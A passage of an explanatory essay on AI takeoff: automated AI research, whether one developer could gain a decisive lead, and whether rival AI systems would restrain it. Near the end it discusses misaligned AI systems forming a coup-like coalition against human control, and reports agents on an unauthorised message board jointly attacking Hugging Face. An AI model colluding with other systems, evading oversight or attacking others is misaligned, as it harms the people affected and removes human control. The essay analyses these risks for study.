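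Growing feedback would produce a speed-up like the one METR found at Anthropic, but a company could get the same result without feedback by training much larger models over the same period. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much computing power each model used, which developers have mostly kept secret since 2024.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes on parts of research and eventually runs whole projects. They disagreed about whether this path is continuous. Most researchers at leading AI companies thought incremental improvements would be enough. Academics were more divided, and several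 expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. One company researcher expected no single moment when self-improvement would begin and thought it would be "much more gradual" than people imagine.

Eleven interviewees named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find the ideas harder. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which is close to what Byrnes calls discernment. Only two clearly rejected the possibility that AI could improve itself recursively.

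The split between company and university researchers is hard to interpret. Company researchers see new systems first, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also have investors to impress. Academics said that their colleagues reward skepticism and may treat talk of an intelligence explosion as cranky. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample was small and not random, and an AI model sorted their answers into categories. The interviews took place before the coding agents of 2026, so some of the researchers may have changed their minds.

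Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind don't commit to either view. They estimate that each year better chips multiply effective computing power by about 1.5, more spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, or roughly 11-fold together. If the supply of chips stopped growing, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain, and algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast to keep up the present rate. AI could therefore be speeding up AI research quite strongly, and the only visible effect would be that progress doesn't slow down.

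They think AI may bring a series of transformative changes instead of a single step when it reaches the human level. This could happen if AI repeatedly ran into a bottleneck and then overcame it, so that growth slowed and sped up several times. After each slowdown, it would be hard to know whether another spurt was coming.

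## Whether one project could pull far ahead

If AI speeds up AI research, it can do so for every developer with a good model, so faster progress alone doesn't put one developer in control. Soares often hears an objection about rivals that relies on this point and also assumes that developers close behind would restrain the leader.

### The 2008 debate

Hanson made the best-known case against a runaway leader in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They argued about "foom", their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Hanson particularly doubted a local intelligence explosion, which *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* describes as one small system quickly becoming far more powerful than the rest of the world combined. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, Hanson thought AI would change the world gradually,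 as farming and industry did, with no single moment when it happened.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until it is so productive that it can enter and dominate most industries. He then asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real example Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few big insights and thousands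 of small ones, which come from a large community of builders and users. He later compared the hope of inventing superintelligence in one project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 trying to forge "industry" by himself.

Hanson also said that the best competitor's lead tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning one round helps a competitor win the next. The lead tends to be small if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need inputs from one another. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced smaller leads than some earlier innovations mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

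Yudkowsky expected that one AI's improvements would not spread to others. If two AI systems with different designs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, as if they were thinking in different languages. They would have similar trouble trading improvements to their code. Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many incompatible styles and then settle on common standards, and that people who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements.

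Hanson was closer to the truth about standards. Most leading language models use the same basic network design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. But he dismissed the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right design as "pure fantasy", and today's models are made in roughly that way. He also defended Cyc, a database of facts about the world that people entered by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the debate, lists Yudkowsky's doubts about Cyc among the predictions that are easy to judge. But Yudkowsky had said he was "emphatically not" using neural networks.

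Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would have to grow to take over the world. Hanson reasoned that because there are about ten billion people, an AI as capable as one person would have to grow about ten-billion-fold. That is 33 doublings, which would take 11 years at one doubling every four months, or 17 months at two a month. Yudkowsky thought that growth of between a hundredfold and a millionfold from a critical point would be enough for an AI to develop nanotechnology, which it could then use to take over. A company that can run a million copies of a human-level system would start much closer to either target.

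### A method that only one team has

Hanson's argument is weakest if most of the gain comes from a single idea. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes the older "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

Sceptics reply that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that people seldom overlook a breakthrough for years in a technology that could be extremely profitable, but points out that it does happen. His examples include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025.

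Far more people are trying to improve AI than ever tried to improve luggage, so the comparison probably overstates how common oversights are in AI. These examples also don't show how long one team could keep its idea secret. A training method in a private data centre is much harder to copy than a suitcase with wheels, which anybody can copy after seeing one. If a method that needs little computing power did leak, the largest developers could use it on a far greater scale than the team that found it. The small team would stay ahead only if its system became powerful enough before the idea got out, but in this scenario that might take just a few weeks.

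### How an ordinary lead could become decisive

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain the power to take over the world even if progress were gradual and many companies shared in it. He thought a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to do this during much of the industrial era. Germany in 1939, for example, could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. If the AI transition runs 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough.

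Hanson's supporters object that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Ten companies each have ten ideas a month. Nine publish theirs, and one keeps its ideas secret. The secretive company can use all 100 new ideas each month, while each of the others can use only the 90 published ones. After two years it is 240 ideas ahead, although it produced only a tenth of the total.

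Christiano replied that companies with valuable technology trade with one another. A project that hoarded its technology would lose access to other companies' private ideas, and it would struggle to pay for chips and energy. He accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and political campaigning.

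Kokotajlo later realized that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example, the other companies need 2.7 months to collect the 240 ideas they lack. If all ten companies become ten times as fast, they need only eight days, and the secretive company would take almost two years at the new pace to rebuild its 2.7-month lead. Most of its progress comes from ideas that everyone can use, so a general speed-up shortens its lead in time.

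The lead would stay the same length in time if each company relied entirely on its own work and they all followed the same path. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. The table shows what a constant three-month lead would mean at different rates of progress. The last column measures ability by time horizon and assumes the leader's is 16 hours.

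| Ability doubles every | Leader's advantage | Rival's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 13.5 hours |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 9.5 hours |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 5.7 hours |
| 1 month | 8 times | 2 hours |
| Half a month | 64 times | 15 minutes |

A rival three months behind the leading project would have a somewhat weaker version of the leader's system if capabilities doubled every four months, roughly the recent pace. If they doubled every half month, the same lag would leave a gap about as large as that between Claude Mythos Preview and a leading model from 2024.

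But if the lead shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, the advantage doesn't grow. When the doubling time falls from four months to half a month, a three-month lead shrinks to about 11 days, and the leader is still 1.7 times ahead. So an ordinary lead is most likely to become decisive if the leader's own AI systems do most of its research and it keeps the results secret. Even after correcting his mistake, Kokotajlo thought a company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

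### The gaps so far

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI reports that the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Globaia counts only 12 changes between companies, so in several cases a company probably overtook its own model.

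These leads are small. At 14 points a year, the ECI rises by less than two points in seven weeks, so the choice of tests could easily determine which model ranks first.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight ECI points. Gaining eight points would normally take almost seven months, so the best closed models must have improved unusually quickly or in large steps. As a rule of thumb, five points equal one doubling of the time horizon, so an eight-point gap means that the open model can handle tasks about a third as long as the closed model can.

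All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, and developers' best models may be private. Around the end of March 2026, a badly configured website revealed that Anthropic had built a model called Mythos. Anthropic considered it too expensive for general release. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #162* that Anthropic was giving cybersecurity workers access first and described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model" in hacking. That was the company's own claim about an unreleased product, but it suggests that the public ranking was out of date.

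Outsiders can put only a minimum on the delay before GPT-6 Astra's release. OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that the unreleased model might have critical hacking abilities, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). It began releasing the model on 3 September, almost four weeks later. A company that held a model back for four months while its rivals released theirs immediately would hide nearly five ECI points of progress, far more than leading models usually gain in seven weeks.

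In 2008, Yudkowsky said his argument would still work if foom took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping the AI secret for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Anthropic's leak supports Hanson up to a point, because outsiders learned that Mythos existed before Anthropic meant to tell them. But they didn't learn how to build it, and nobody had to decide whether to stop it.

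### Why developers have stayed close

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a leading company that begins to pull away from its rivals around the end of that year. The company's AI helps produce better training data and algorithms, which lead to better AI, so its advantage compounds. In reality, several developers were at about the same level at the end of 2025, and the developer in first place on the ECI kept changing in 2026.

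The forecast was wrong about the date, but the mechanism could still operate later. The feedback from using AI in AI research probably isn't strong enough yet to sustain itself, so it may also have been too weak for one company to pull ahead of the others. If the feedback became stronger, one company should begin to stay at the top for longer, unless it kept its best models private.

Mowshowitz gives several reasons for the parity so far. One company's success pushes the others to try harder. He discusses a comparison with the four-minute mile, which Roger Bannister first broke in 1954 and John Landy broke 46 days later. Ideas also leak between companies. Once OpenAI had shown that o1 was possible, several companies saw the main idea and quickly copied it. Engineers take what they know to new employers. Companies also train models on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation,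 and they can study those outputs for clues to how that model works. Everyone's computing power is also growing at the same time.

He also thinks the companies are further apart than they look. Those behind have a reason to rush out new models and focus on well-known tests, so the gap in scores is smaller than the gap in usefulness. That spring he thought Google's models scored well but were somewhat behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's in practice, and that xAI and Meta had fallen much further behind. He predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would pull further ahead of the rest because better tools were making their own staff faster. He adds that a company a year behind used to be half a generation of models behind, and would now be several generations behind.

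Several of these explanations require the leader to release its models. Rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't access, and they may not know there is anything to copy. Engineers would still change jobs, but if a move takes three months, ability would double less than once in that time at the recent pace, and six times if it doubled every half month. More computing power would help rivals even if the leader kept its models secret, though perhaps not enough if the leader had a much better method. Recent parity is therefore good evidence about companies that sell their best models soon after building them, but much weaker evidence about a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research.

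### Whether rivals would restrain the leader

A leader could be dangerous without being far ahead if nobody were able or willing to stop it. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a reader's notes on Christiano's dispute with MIRI, tries to reconstruct why he expects no single winner. On this reading, the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they can fight back fairly effectively. This assumes that their AI is on their side, which Soares doubts.

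Suppose five developers have equally capable systems, each with a 20% chance of being misaligned. If the failures are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one system is misaligned but only a 0.03% chance that all five are. People would often face a dangerous system, but they would almost always have a trustworthy one to use against it. If the systems share their flaws completely, either all five are misaligned or none is. The chance of facing a dangerous system falls to 20%, but in that case people would have no trustworthy system to use against it.

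Real developers are somewhere between these extremes. Companies that use the same ideas, hire one another's engineers and train on one another's outputs will probably repeat some of the same mistakes. Emergent misalignment, for instance, occurs in several families of models. This creates a tension in the objection about rivals, because the practices that keep their systems close in ability also make those systems less independent as safeguards.

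Misaligned systems could also cooperate without sharing the same goals. If two systems expect people to retrain them, each might prefer a share of control to helping people defeat the other. Kokotajlo has described something like this as the most plausible disaster, in which powerful AI systems form a coalition to overturn human control, much as the organisers of a coup do. Even without a plot, competition between AI systems might not protect people. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that if many AI systems traded improvements and advanced together, humans would be like a country that nobody could invest in and that couldn't adopt new technology.

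One incident provides a little evidence on whether agents restrain one another. In July 2026, about 700 of the 1,200 or so OpenAI agents that shared an unauthorised message board joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR. The other 500 or so stayed out but did not prevent it. The restraint came from OpenAI, which moved to contain the agents after working out that they were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). All the agents came from one developer, so we can't tell whether a rival's systems would have resisted or joined in.

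Trustworthy rivals of equal ability could still fail if attack is easier than defence. The evidence from computer security is mixed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos to find and fix such flaws before its public release. A lead can help defenders in this way, but here it did so because Anthropic chose to share its model with them.

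A disclosure also protects nobody until someone fixes the flaw and users install the fix. If defenders fix 99% of 1,500 flaws, 15 remain, and an attacker may need only one. Mowshowitz thinks that defenders win in most cases but that attackers are getting many more attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, an attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000.

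Defence may be harder still in biology, which worries both Soares and his critics. A rival AI might design a vaccine as fast as the first AI designed a disease, but people would still have to make and distribute the vaccine while the disease spread by itself. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, one case would become about a billion in three months. Even if the rival's AI were as capable as the attacker's, the vaccine would come too late for most of those people.
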